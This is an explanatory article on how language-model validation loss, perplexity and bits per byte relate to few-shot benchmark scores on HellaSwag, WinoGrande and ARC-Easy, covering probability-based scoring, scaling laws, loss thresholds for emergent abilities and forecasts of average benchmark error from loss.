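# Few-shot benchmark scores and validation loss across language model sizes

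## What validation loss and few-shot accuracy measure

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text, called the training corpus, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. This produces a base model, which developers usually then fine-tune into an assistant or an agent.

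Researchers judge base models mainly by validation loss and benchmark scores. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. A benchmark score is the number of questions the model answers correctly from a fixed set with known answers. Loss takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly as models grow, but hardly anyone wants a low loss for its own sake. Benchmark scores are closer to what people want to know, but they are noisier and harder to forecast. Much pretraining research therefore depends on the hope that changes that lower a small model's loss will also make a large model better at answering questions.

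### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

To measure validation loss, a researcher takes text held out from training and reads off, at each position, the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.05 costs 3.0, and a probability of one in a thousand costs 6.9. Validation loss, also known as cross-entropy loss, is the average over all n tokens:

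L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, e^L, and some people find it easier to picture. A loss of 3.0 nats per token is a perplexity of about 20, the same as if the model always gave equal probability to 20 tokens, including the correct one.

Neither number allows a fair comparison between models that cut text into tokens differently. A tokenizer with long tokens leaves fewer predictions per page and makes each of them harder. Bits per byte gets round this by spreading the total loss over the bytes of the text, whose number does not depend on the model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give the conversion:

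bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × L ÷ ln 2

A model with a loss of 3.0 nats per token and an average of 4.5 bytes per token has a loss of about 0.96 bits per byte. A second model with a loss of 2.5 nats per token but shorter tokens, averaging 3.6 bytes, does slightly worse at 1.00 bits per byte, even though its perplexity is 12 rather than 20.

Validation loss also depends on how many tokens a model can read at once, because evaluators often split longer documents into separate chunks. The first tokens of each chunk are hard to predict because they have little text before them. Biderman and colleagues point out that a model with a longer window gets a lower loss partly because its text is split into fewer chunks. Overlapping the chunks reduces this effect. The text also has to be new to the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) measured the perplexity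 of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, but left out four tests built from Wikipedia because the training corpus contained them. It reported a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, a collection older than the modern internet. A model can do well on one kind of text and badly on another, so its loss depends on the text used to measure it.

### Three benchmarks

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage from four endings. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is running about to avoid a bath. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs off again; in one of the wrong ones, she climbs into a bathtub with it. For *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took the passages from video captions and WikiHow articles. They generated the wrong endings with a language model and kept those that another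 model, BERT, had trouble telling from real ones. People got 95.6% of the items right, and the best model of the time got 47.3%. Because a language model wrote the wrong endings, they are fairly probable text themselves, so the difference in probability that a model must use to pick the right one may be small.

WinoGrande is a fill-in-the-blank test with two options. In one item, John moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to make space, and the model must choose "garage" or "backyard" to complete "The ___ is small." In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to write pairs of nearly identical sentences in which changing one word flips the answer. In one pair, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so he had less time (or more time) to get ready for school. The researchers then used simple classifiers to discard items whose answers could be guessed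 from statistical patterns in the wording, which left about a third of the remaining items without the other half of their pair. People score 94%. The final test set's labels are secret, so researchers usually report results on the 1,267 validation items. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), the correct answers to these items are split evenly between the two positions, so a model that always picked the first option would get about half of them right.

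ARC-Easy consists of multiple-choice school science questions, such as whether Earth's core is mainly made of basalt, iron, magma or quartz. For *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), Clark, Cowhey and colleagues collected 7,787 questions written for pupils of about 8 to 13 and ran two simple programs on them. One program searched a web corpus for a sentence stating the answer, and the other measured how strongly the words of the question and of each option tend to occur together. Questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the remaining 5,197 became the Easy Set. For an Easy question on what a barometer measures, the search program found several web sentences that state the answer. A model that has learned to predict such sentences needs little else to answer the question.

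The table gives each benchmark's chance level (the accuracy of random guessing) and the scores of a weak and a strong base model. The scores come from *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests. *OLMES* uses five solved examples in the prompt and a sample of 1,000 items from each of the two larger sets.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance level | Items in the usual split | Pythia-1B | Llama3-70B |
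|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 10,042 | 48.0% | 89.5% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | 1,267 | 52.7% | 84.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 4 (a few items have 3 or 5) | about 25% | 2,376 | 63.4% | 89.6% |

Raw percentages mislead when benchmarks have different chance levels. Pythia-1B has a higher raw score on WinoGrande than on HellaSwag. Computing (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) rescales each score so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect score gets 1. On this scale, the model gets 0.31 on HellaSwag and 0.05 on WinoGrande, where it does barely better than guessing.

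### Scoring by probability

A base model taking one of these tests usually writes no answer at all. The evaluator works from its probabilities. For the question about Earth's core the procedure is:

1. Write a prompt that stops where the answer should begin: the question, then "Answer:".
2. Attach one option, say "iron", run the model over the whole string, and read off the probability of each token of the option given everything before it.
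3. Add up the logarithms: ln P(option | question) = Σ ln p(tokenⱼ | question, earlier tokens of the option).
4. Do the same for basalt, magma and quartz.
5. Divide each sum by the length of the option, if the convention for that benchmark calls for it, and count the option with the highest result as the model's answer.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's highest-scoring option is correct. Both accuracy and validation loss are computed from the log-probabilities of tokens. Averaging the negative log-probabilities of only the correct options, per byte or per token, gives the answer loss, which is a validation loss on an unusual kind of text. Accuracy instead compares the correct option with the wrong ones and records only which scored highest.

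Step 5 matters because every extra token lowers the sum, so raw sums favour short options. Suppose one ending has 20 characters and a log-probability of −12, and another has 45 characters and −18. The short ending has the higher raw sum, but the long one scores higher per character, at −0.40 against −0.60. Gu and colleagues tried several corrections for this on 15 base models. On HellaSwag, the same models averaged 57.5% accuracy with raw sums and 74.5% after division by the number of characters. On ARC-Easy, where the options are short, the same division raised the average only from 77.0% to 78.7%. A different correction, which divides the probability of an option by its probability without the question, lowered the ARC-Easy average to 70.0%.

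For WinoGrande, the evaluator instead puts each option into the blank and scores the text that comes after it. For the couch item, the evaluator compares the probability of "is small" after "The garage" with its probability after "The backyard". The scored words are identical, so length doesn't affect the comparison, and neither does whether the model finds "garage" a likelier word than "backyard". The drawback is that the result depends entirely on how much the noun changes the probability of the few tokens after it. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, left WinoGrande out of their main forecasts because both its answer loss and its accuracy were noisy.

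In a second format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters. Weak models cannot use this format. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Pythia-6.7B got 72.6% on ARC-Easy when the evaluator scored the answers as continuations, but 24.9% when it scored letters, which is about what guessing would give. Llama3-70B did better with letters, scoring 97.7% against 89.6% with continuations. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, even strong models mostly still scored higher with continuations, probably because pretraining teaches models to pick the most natural continuation of a text. A comparison across model sizes can therefore show a jump in accuracy that comes from a change of format and does not appear in the loss.

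Brown and colleagues used "few-shot" for a prompt that gives some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, before the question, with no change to the model's parameters. Five examples are now common, and a zero-shot prompt has none. The examples show the model what kind of answer is expected, so they help more when that would otherwise be unclear. On HellaSwag, where it was already clear, GPT-3 scored 78.9% zero-shot and 79.3% few-shot. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, examples let the model infer that the answer is exactly one word, and its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. The same format made the smallest model in the series much less accurate. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation setups on 26 models of two billion parameters in four languages. Five examples gave a more useful signal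 than none in 70% of the comparisons, and the clearest gain was that scores rose more steadily during training.

### The scaling law

Validation loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and data. The usual formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to a set of trained models. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and a finite amount of training text. With a = 0.3, to take a round figure, ten times the parameters would halve the first penalty and leave the second untouched. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, the form goes back to Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues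 made it popular in 2022.

Training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is roughly 6ND. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to trade parameters against tokens. Minimising L with the product ND held constant gives the condition a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b. The best N then grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)), and putting these back into the formula gives

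L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

With both exponents at 0.3, a hundred times the compute only halves the part of the loss that training can still remove. Brown and colleagues found that a power law relating loss to compute in smaller models held for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only slight deviations.

This steadiness is the main reason researchers forecast loss rather than scores. Every token of the validation text contributes to the loss, which has no floor at chance level and no ceiling at 100%. Benchmark scores have both, and they can stay at chance over a wide range of model sizes before they change. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from N and D, they were off by more than 30 points on average. Predicting the answer loss first, and then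 accuracy from that loss, cut the average error to about 4 points.

The law describes well-tuned models, though, and small models are hard to tune. Lourie and colleagues fitted it to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many training settings, such as learning rates, they tried at each size. They saw no law when they tried 4 settings, but it was accurate when they tried 256. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A poor loss in a small experiment may simply mean that the researchers tried too few settings.

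### Four meanings of "scores track loss"

People who say that benchmark scores track loss may mean any of four things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

People who link validation loss to few-shot accuracy most often mean that the two correlate across model sizes. Brown and colleagues wrote that loss "correlates well with many downstream tasks", and that improvements in loss lead to consistent gains. Their evidence was a series of eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The larger models had lower loss and, on most tasks, higher scores. This series can't show that lower loss causes higher scores, because more compute improves both whether or not one affects the other.

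A little algebra shows how bad this can get. Let x be the logarithm of compute, and suppose that

loss = −c·x + u and score = d·x + v

where c and d are positive constants and u and v are unrelated accidents of each training run. If compute spreads each quantity three times as widely as the accidents do, the correlation between loss and score is −9/(9 + 1), or −0.9. If it spreads them ten times as widely, the correlation is −0.99. Yet among models with equal compute the correlation is zero, and knowing the loss tells us nothing about the score. A near-perfect correlation across a wide range of sizes is what we should expect even in a world where loss is useless for choosing between two models of the same size. And scores at the same size do vary. In the results of Gu and colleagues, three models with about a billion parameters each, Pythia-1B, TinyLlama-1.1B and OLMo-1B, score 48.0%, 60.8%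 and 65.2% on HellaSwag. The last of these is within a point of Pythia-6.7B.

A stronger claim is that models of all sizes lie on one curve, so that a small model trained for a long time and a larger one trained briefly get the same score whenever they have the same loss. Comparing models that differ in size and training length tests whether anything besides loss affects the score. Bhagia and colleagues found such curves for the answer loss, using models from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each size trained for four different lengths. All the models were trained on the same corpus, which is probably essential. Lourie and colleagues assume that models with equal loss have equal abilities if their pretraining data is the same, an idea they take from work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues and call "perplexity-capability correspondence".

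A developer choosing between two training recipes needs to know whether loss correctly ranks models of similar size. Score differences between such models are much smaller than across sizes, often close to the benchmark's sampling error, and differences in compute no longer strengthen the correlation between loss and accuracy. The ranking can also depend on how the benchmark is scored. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models of two billion parameters under two defensible scoring setups, both with five examples in the prompt. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a Kendall's τ of −0.6 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and −1 is exact reversal. The training corpus that was best under one setup was worst under the other, so no ranking by loss could have agreed with both.

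The last meaning is extrapolation, which uses a curve fitted on small models to predict the score of a larger one. This works only if the forecaster predicts the larger model's loss correctly and the curve still holds at that loss. Bhagia and colleagues predicted the scores of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from small ones that together used about 1% of the compute. Their HellaSwag predictions were within two points. On ARC-Easy, a single curve fit the small models well, but the forecast of the large models' answer loss was 13% to 16% too high, and the predicted accuracies were 9% to 11% too low.

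## Scores and loss across sizes when the training text is the same

OpenAI trained the eight GPT-3 models on the same mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia, for 300 billion tokens each, and published every model's score on every benchmark. This makes the series convenient for comparing loss with few-shot accuracy. Brown and colleagues plotted the validation losses as curves and fitted a power law to them, L = 2.57 · C^(−0.048), where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. For the largest model, 6ND is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. The other losses in the table are calculated the same way. The scores are few-shot, with up to 20 solved examples for HellaSwag and 50 for each of the other two benchmarks.

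| Parameters | Estimated loss (nats per token) | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.45 | 33.5% | 51.3% | 42.7% |
| 350 million | 2.34 | 43.1% | 52.6% | 51.0% |
| 760 million | 2.25 | 51.3% | 57.5% | 58.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.19 | 54.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 2.7 billion | 2.12 | 62.9% | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.03 | 67.3% | 67.4% | 65.8% |
| 13 billion | 1.96 | 71.3% | 70.0% | 69.1% |
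| 175 billion | 1.73 | 79.3% | 77.7% | 70.1% |

The losses are approximate. The power law gives the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute. OpenAI trained the smaller models on far more tokens than was optimal for their compute, so their true losses are probably somewhat higher. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a 2020 blog post by Lukas Finnveden that plots the same models' scores against loss, gives the fourth model a loss of 2.2, in line with the estimate here.

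All three scores rise at each step up in model size. Their correlations with the estimated loss are −0.98 for HellaSwag, −0.99 for WinoGrande and −0.94 for ARC-Easy. The rates of improvement differ between benchmarks and change with size. HellaSwag gains about 8 points per 0.1 nats between the two smallest models but only 3.5 between the two largest. ARC-Easy gains 8.3 points on the first step and 1 point on the last, even though the loss drops most on the last step. ARC-Easy has 2,376 questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the final gain may be noise.

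Scores above 70% were possible on ARC-Easy, since Llama3-70B later scored 89.6%. The scoring method may be part of the problem. Brown and colleagues divided the probability of each ARC option by its probability without the question, because this had helped on their development questions. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the same kind of correction lowered average ARC-Easy accuracy by seven points.

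WinoGrande has the opposite problem, since it gives almost no evidence about which of the two smallest GPT-3 models is better. A model that guesses on its 1,267 two-option items will score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of cases. Both models fall inside that range, and the 760-million-parameter model is the first to score clearly above it. HellaSwag separates the two smallest models by almost ten points. Brown and colleagues also measured the loss of six still smaller models, with as few as 100,000 parameters, but reported no benchmark scores for them.

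The benchmark score that corresponds to a given loss also depends on the prompt. On HellaSwag, the zero-shot and few-shot scores are within half a point of each other for both the smallest and largest models. On WinoGrande, solved examples did not help the smallest model (52.0% without them, 51.3% with them) but raised the largest from 70.2% to 77.7%. WinoGrande accuracy therefore rises more steeply as loss falls when the prompt includes examples, even though the models and their losses are the same.

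Finnveden's post covers eleven categories of task and rescales each score for chance. In most categories, scores rise at similar rates and look roughly linear against the logarithm of the loss. The exceptions are arithmetic, word scrambling and ANLI, a set of questions about whether a statement is consistent with a description, which crowd workers wrote to fool language models. Brown and colleagues report few-shot accuracy on two-digit addition of 11.9% at 6.7 billion parameters, 55.5% at 13 billion and 100% at 175 billion. On the first round of ANLI, where guessing gets a third right, the seven smaller models score between 30.9% and 33.5%, and the largest reaches only 36.8%. The smaller models' scores showed some sign of this difference, since addition accuracy rose from 2.0% at 125 million parameters to 8.9% at 2.7 billion, but they did not show how steep the later rise would be.

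Because every GPT-3 model was trained on the same number of tokens, loss falls with each increase in size, and the series can't separate the effect of size on scores from the effect of loss. Separating them requires a small model and a large one trained differently so that they reach the same loss.

### One curve for several sizes

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of seven sizes: 300 million, 540 million, 1 billion, 1.5 billion, 3 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. All shared a tokenizer, an architecture similar to Meta's LLaMA models, and a training corpus with four English tokens for every Chinese one.

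In the first experiment, they trained the 1.5- and 6-billion-parameter models on 3 trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on 12 tasks. They recorded training loss, which should be close to validation loss here because 93.4% of the documents never repeated, so the models were mostly predicting text they had not seen before.

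| Task type | English | Chinese | Prompt | Scores as loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible continuation | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Zero-shot | Rise from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun or blank refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Zero-shot | Rise from the start |
| Factual recall | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Few-shot | Rise from the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | Few-shot | Rise from the start |
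| School, university and professional exams | MMLU | C-Eval | Few-shot | At chance until a loss of about 2.2 |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K in translation | Few-shot, with worked reasoning | At chance until a loss of about 2.2 |

Du and colleagues plotted score against loss, and the three models' points fell on a single curve for each task. They also plotted the same scores against training compute, which gave separate curves for the three sizes on most tasks. A small model late in training scored about the same as a larger one early in training when their losses were equal. If size helped scores in some way that loss does not capture, the larger models should have scored higher at equal loss. This comparison was not possible with the GPT-3 series.

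This result was not guaranteed, because a model's accuracy on a question depends on its answer loss for that question, whereas the training loss is an average over every token in the corpus. Du and colleagues point out that losses vary from document to document. If the corpus contains nothing like the question, the answer loss also depends on how well the model generalises, and a larger model might generalise better at the same training loss. On these 12 tasks, any such advantage was too small to see. The loss on the mixed corpus predicted both English and Chinese scores well.

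Loss and score correlate very strongly on tasks whose scores rise from the start (−0.994 for HellaSwag and −0.988 for WinoGrande) and less strongly on MMLU (−0.903). Du and colleagues take the strong correlations as a sign that the sizes share a curve, but correlation is a weak test of that. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points across the checkpoints and one size always scored a point higher than another at equal loss, an otherwise perfect correlation would weaken only to −0.999. The plots are better evidence. They rule out large gaps between sizes but not gaps of about a point, which can matter to a developer comparing two similar models.

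A checkpoint from partway through a long run is also worse than a model whose training was planned to end at that point, because developers normally lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, on a schedule that ends with the run. For the second experiment, Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 more models from scratch, each on a schedule that matched the length of its run. The models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their final scores largely fell on shared curves as well. When the researchers added checkpoints from within these runs, the trend was the same but the points scattered more.

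Du and colleagues also looked at models from other groups. For LLaMA, at 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, they read losses and scores off the published graphs. Most points followed one trend, but during roughly the first tenth of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Smoothing in the published graphs may have caused this, but they couldn't test this without LLaMA checkpoints. For Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints, they computed the loss themselves on a corpus called the Pile. Models of different sizes followed the same curve of score against loss on all six benchmarks, which included WinoGrande and ARC-Easy. The Pythia result is more convincing than the LLaMA one because they measured the losses directly.

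Each of these comparisons stays within one family of models. Losses from different families, with their different text and tokenizers, are not comparable.

### Loss thresholds

On MMLU, C-Eval and both versions of GSM8K, all three models in the first experiment scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The 28 models in the second experiment stayed close to chance on these tasks. The 2.2 figure is specific to this corpus and tokenizer, and the fourth GPT-3 model's similar estimated loss is a coincidence.

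Du and colleagues used this pattern to redefine emergent abilities. The term had meant abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They propose that an ability is emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss do not. On a scale where guessing gets 0, the score is

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss L falls. The older definition follows as a special case. If every model reads the same number of tokens, loss is a floor plus A/N^a, so it crosses η at one particular size:

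N = (A / (η − floor))^(1/a)

Suppose the floor is 1.8, a is 0.3, and a model with a billion parameters has a loss of 2.4. Reaching a threshold of 2.2 requires cutting the loss above the floor from 0.6 to 0.4, which takes about 3.9 billion parameters. Someone who varied only size would conclude that the ability appears at 3.9 billion. But the floor depends on the amount of training text, so the billion-parameter model might also cross the threshold if trained on enough extra tokens. Something like this may have happened with LLaMA-13B, which outperformed GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, after training on more tokens and better-filtered text.

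Du and colleagues think these four tasks are simply harder. Two facts count against another possible explanation, an inability to handle lettered options, which kept Pythia-6.7B at chance in the tests by Gu and colleagues. First, RACE uses a prompt similar to MMLU's, yet its scores rose from the start, perhaps because RACE supplies an article to read while MMLU relies on what the model already knows. Second, GSM8K has no options, since the model has to write out the answer.

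Another objection is that the threshold comes from the scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in ability come from measures such as accuracy, under which a model gets no credit for moving closer to the right answer. Du and colleagues therefore rescored the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others) and averages the total over questions, so lower is better.

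The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score was already improving before the threshold, but this doesn't necessarily support Schaeffer and colleagues, because the score can improve without any knowledge of the answers. On four-option questions with the correct letters evenly spread, a model that has learned nothing about the questions gets a Brier score of 1.5 if it always puts all its probability on A, and (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. Du and colleagues treat 0.75 as the score for guessing, and the models beat it only after their loss had fallen below the threshold.

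This is good evidence against the scoring explanation for these two exams, but it does not prove that the models learn nothing relevant above the threshold. At any one checkpoint, a real advantage over guessing could go unnoticed if it were less than about 0.7 points on MMLU, which has 14,042 test questions, or about 2.4 points on C-Eval, which has 1,346.

Whether a task improves smoothly or only after a threshold may also depend on where a series of models starts. WinoGrande scores rose from the start for Du and colleagues, yet the two smallest GPT-3 models scored at chance. Perhaps WinoGrande also has a threshold, at a loss so high that most of the models in these studies had already passed it. If so, a benchmark that is flat across a set of small models might become useful at a slightly lower loss, but the flat scores can't be used to tell how much lower. Du and colleagues reach the same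 conclusion about forecasting, and add that there may be no new thresholds at losses below those they reached.

### Small models and scarce text

In all of this work, loss fell because a model was larger or was trained on more text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) lowered it by other means in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low a loss they could reach with unlimited compute, using models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

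The usual approach is to repeat the text and enlarge the model, and it soon stopped working. The models began to memorise the training text, validation loss rose again, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model ended up worse than the one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, fixed this. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the customary one. With it, loss fell steadily with size along the curve

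L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions, which gives 3.78 at 150 million parameters and 3.47 at 1.4 billion. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models worked better still. Three models of 300 million parameters each, combined in this way, had a lower loss than the 3.43 that the curve gives for a single model of unlimited size.

Kim and colleagues designed these recipes to lower validation loss, and benchmark scores also improved. Their best ensemble outperformed their best model without the stronger weight decay by 9% on average over ARC-Easy, SciQ (another set of science questions) and PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks). So a lower loss went with higher scores even when it came from better use of the same text. But the result only compares the best recipe with the baseline, on an average of three benchmarks, so it gives little help in choosing between two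 recipes whose losses differ by 0.02. An ensemble also uses more parameters in total than any of its members.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, went down to 14 million parameters and up to 600 million. They gave the models between 30 million and 30 billion tokens of fresh text, then stretched it either by repeating it or by having another language model paraphrase it. Their formula adds one term to the usual scaling law:

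L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η (unrelated to the threshold above) is the value of each one relative to a fresh token. η shrinks as D′ grows. For a 600-million-parameter model with 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted constants imply that four extra passes over the text are worth about as much as new text 2.5 times as long as the original, and that endless repetition is worth about as much as new text four times as long.

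After this conversion, runs on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text all fall close to one curve relating loss to the amount of text. The typical error is 2% to 4% of the loss. At a loss of 3, a 4% error is 0.12 nats, about the estimated gap between the two smallest GPT-3 models. Qin and colleagues report that improvements in validation loss carried over to benchmark scores across their training settings. The paraphrased runs are the hardest test of this, because the paraphrasing model rewrote documents as questions, FAQs, tables and mathematics, which look more like benchmark items than ordinary web pages do. The validation text stayed in its original form. If training on questions helps a model answer them without making it better at predicting web pages, its scores could rise with no change in its loss.

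## Predicting average benchmark error from loss in 104 models

If models trained on the same text share a curve of score against loss, a formula for that curve could predict the scores of models not yet trained. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a formula and tests it on 104 models. The formula predicts a model's average error over a set of benchmarks, where error is the share of questions the model gets wrong.

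They trained models on C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, three public corpora that consist wholly or mostly of web pages. On each corpus, they trained models of four small sizes (11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters) on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, and a few models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives close to the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, but developers often use far more because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. Meta, for example, trained Llama 2 7B on about 290 tokens per parameter. They measured every model's validation loss on held-out C4 text.

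### The tasks in the average

The researchers tested every model on 46 tasks from LLM-Foundry, a public test suite, and averaged the error over 17 of them. To measure "signal, not noise", they chose the tasks on which at least one of the 154-million-parameter models scored at least 10 points above chance.

ARC-Easy qualified, and HellaSwag counts twice, zero-shot and with ten examples. WinoGrande and MMLU did not qualify, although the 273-item Winograd test that inspired WinoGrande did. WinoGrande's exclusion fits the GPT-3 results, in which a model of similar size scored at chance on it. The other qualifying tasks range from reading comprehension (SQuAD, CoQA) to balancing brackets.

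Small tasks could qualify by luck. One of the 17, Novel Concepts, has only 32 questions and a chance level of 25%. A model that guesses would reach the required 35% about 8% of the time, and any of 24 models could have done so.

### The curve

The forecast has two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to error. For the first step, Gadre and colleagues took the usual scaling law, E + A/N^a + B/D^b, and assumed that the two exponents are equal. They then rewrote it in terms of compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M = D/N. Since C = 6ND, N is √(C/6M) and D is √(CM/6), which gives

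L = E + (P·M^s + Q·M^(−s)) · C^(−s)

where s is half the old exponent and P and Q are constants. Training a model for longer than is optimal changes the factor in brackets, but the loss above E still falls at the same rate as compute grows.

The second step is the loss-to-accuracy curve:

error = ε − k · exp(−γL)

- ε is the error that the curve approaches when the loss is very high. It should be close to the error from guessing, which averages 81% over the 17 tasks. The fitted values are slightly higher, at 85% to 87%.
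- γ controls how fast the error falls. At the RedPajama value of 0.715, lowering the loss by one nat roughly doubles the distance between the error and ε.
- k sets the size of that distance. Formally it is the distance at a loss of zero, which no model reaches.

In terms of perplexity, the same curve is the power law ε − k · perplexity^(−γ). The curve gets steeper as the loss falls. On RedPajama, a 0.1-nat drop in loss lowers the error by about 1.3 points at a loss of 3.5 and by about 2.6 points at a loss of 2.5.

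The published constants are enough to work out a forecast. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion RedPajama tokens, M is 20 and the calculation is:

C = 6 × 6.9 billion × 138 billion = 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

L = 1.84 + (212 · 20^0.136 + 367 · 20^(−0.136)) · C^(−0.136) = 1.84 + 0.62 = 2.46

error = 0.857 − 2.21 · exp(−0.715 × 2.46) = 0.857 − 0.381 = 0.476

The model should therefore get 47.6% of the answers wrong on average. Rounding in the published constants could move this by several tenths of a point. The same calculation for all three corpora gives:

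| Training corpus | ε | k | γ | Predicted loss on C4 text | Predicted average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.850 | 2.08 | 0.756 | 2.29 | 48.2% |
| RedPajama | 0.857 | 2.21 | 0.715 | 2.46 | 47.6% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.865 | 2.21 | 0.707 | 2.42 | 46.5% |

### How accurate the forecasts were

Gadre and colleagues fitted the loss formula to five small models per corpus. They added a sixth model, with 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 28 billion tokens, to fit the error curve. Training all six took about a twentieth of the compute used for the 6.9-billion-parameter run. That total excludes the runs used to choose the tasks, the longest of which would increase it by about a third.

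On RedPajama, the forecast loss of the 6.9-billion-parameter model was within 0.7% of the measured value, and the forecast average error was within 0.05%. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, the forecast loss was again within 0.7%, but the forecast average error was off by 3.6%. These percentages are relative to the measured values, so a 3.6% miss on an error near 50% is about 1.8 percentage points.

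The 0.05% miss is partly luck, since it is only about 0.02 points and a single extra correct answer on Novel Concepts moves the 17-task average by 0.18 points. The results for the other corpora (0.14% on C4 and 2.94% on RefinedWeb) and for the 900-billion-token run suggest that predictions will typically miss by one or two points. Such predictions are still useful. The RedPajama curve puts the largest model used in the fit at 55.7% error, and assuming no improvement from there would have missed by about 8 points. But the predictions are too coarse to compare models with similar scores, such as the two target models, which the curve puts only 2.2 points apart.

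The forecasts also depend heavily on the largest model in the fit. Without it, the forecast for the 6.9-billion-parameter model is off by 10.6% instead of 0.05% on RedPajama, and by 15.8% instead of 2.9% on RefinedWeb. Predicting benchmark error therefore takes more compute than predicting loss, for which the five small models were enough.

Gadre and colleagues also ranked the nine models with at least 1.4 billion parameters by predicted error, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the true ranking. Some of those models had over 20 times the compute of others, which makes them easier to rank.

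### Single tasks

Forecasts for individual tasks were much less accurate. The table gives the relative prediction error for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, with brackets showing the error when the fit leaves out the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

| | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 29.0% (0.9%) | 5.2% (8.1%) | 26.1% (15.4%) |
| HellaSwag | 79.6% (61.8%) | 25.7% (31.0%) | 82.0% (6.5%) |
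| LAMBADA | 15.0% (2.0%) | 14.4% (11.1%) | 16.6% (6.3%) |
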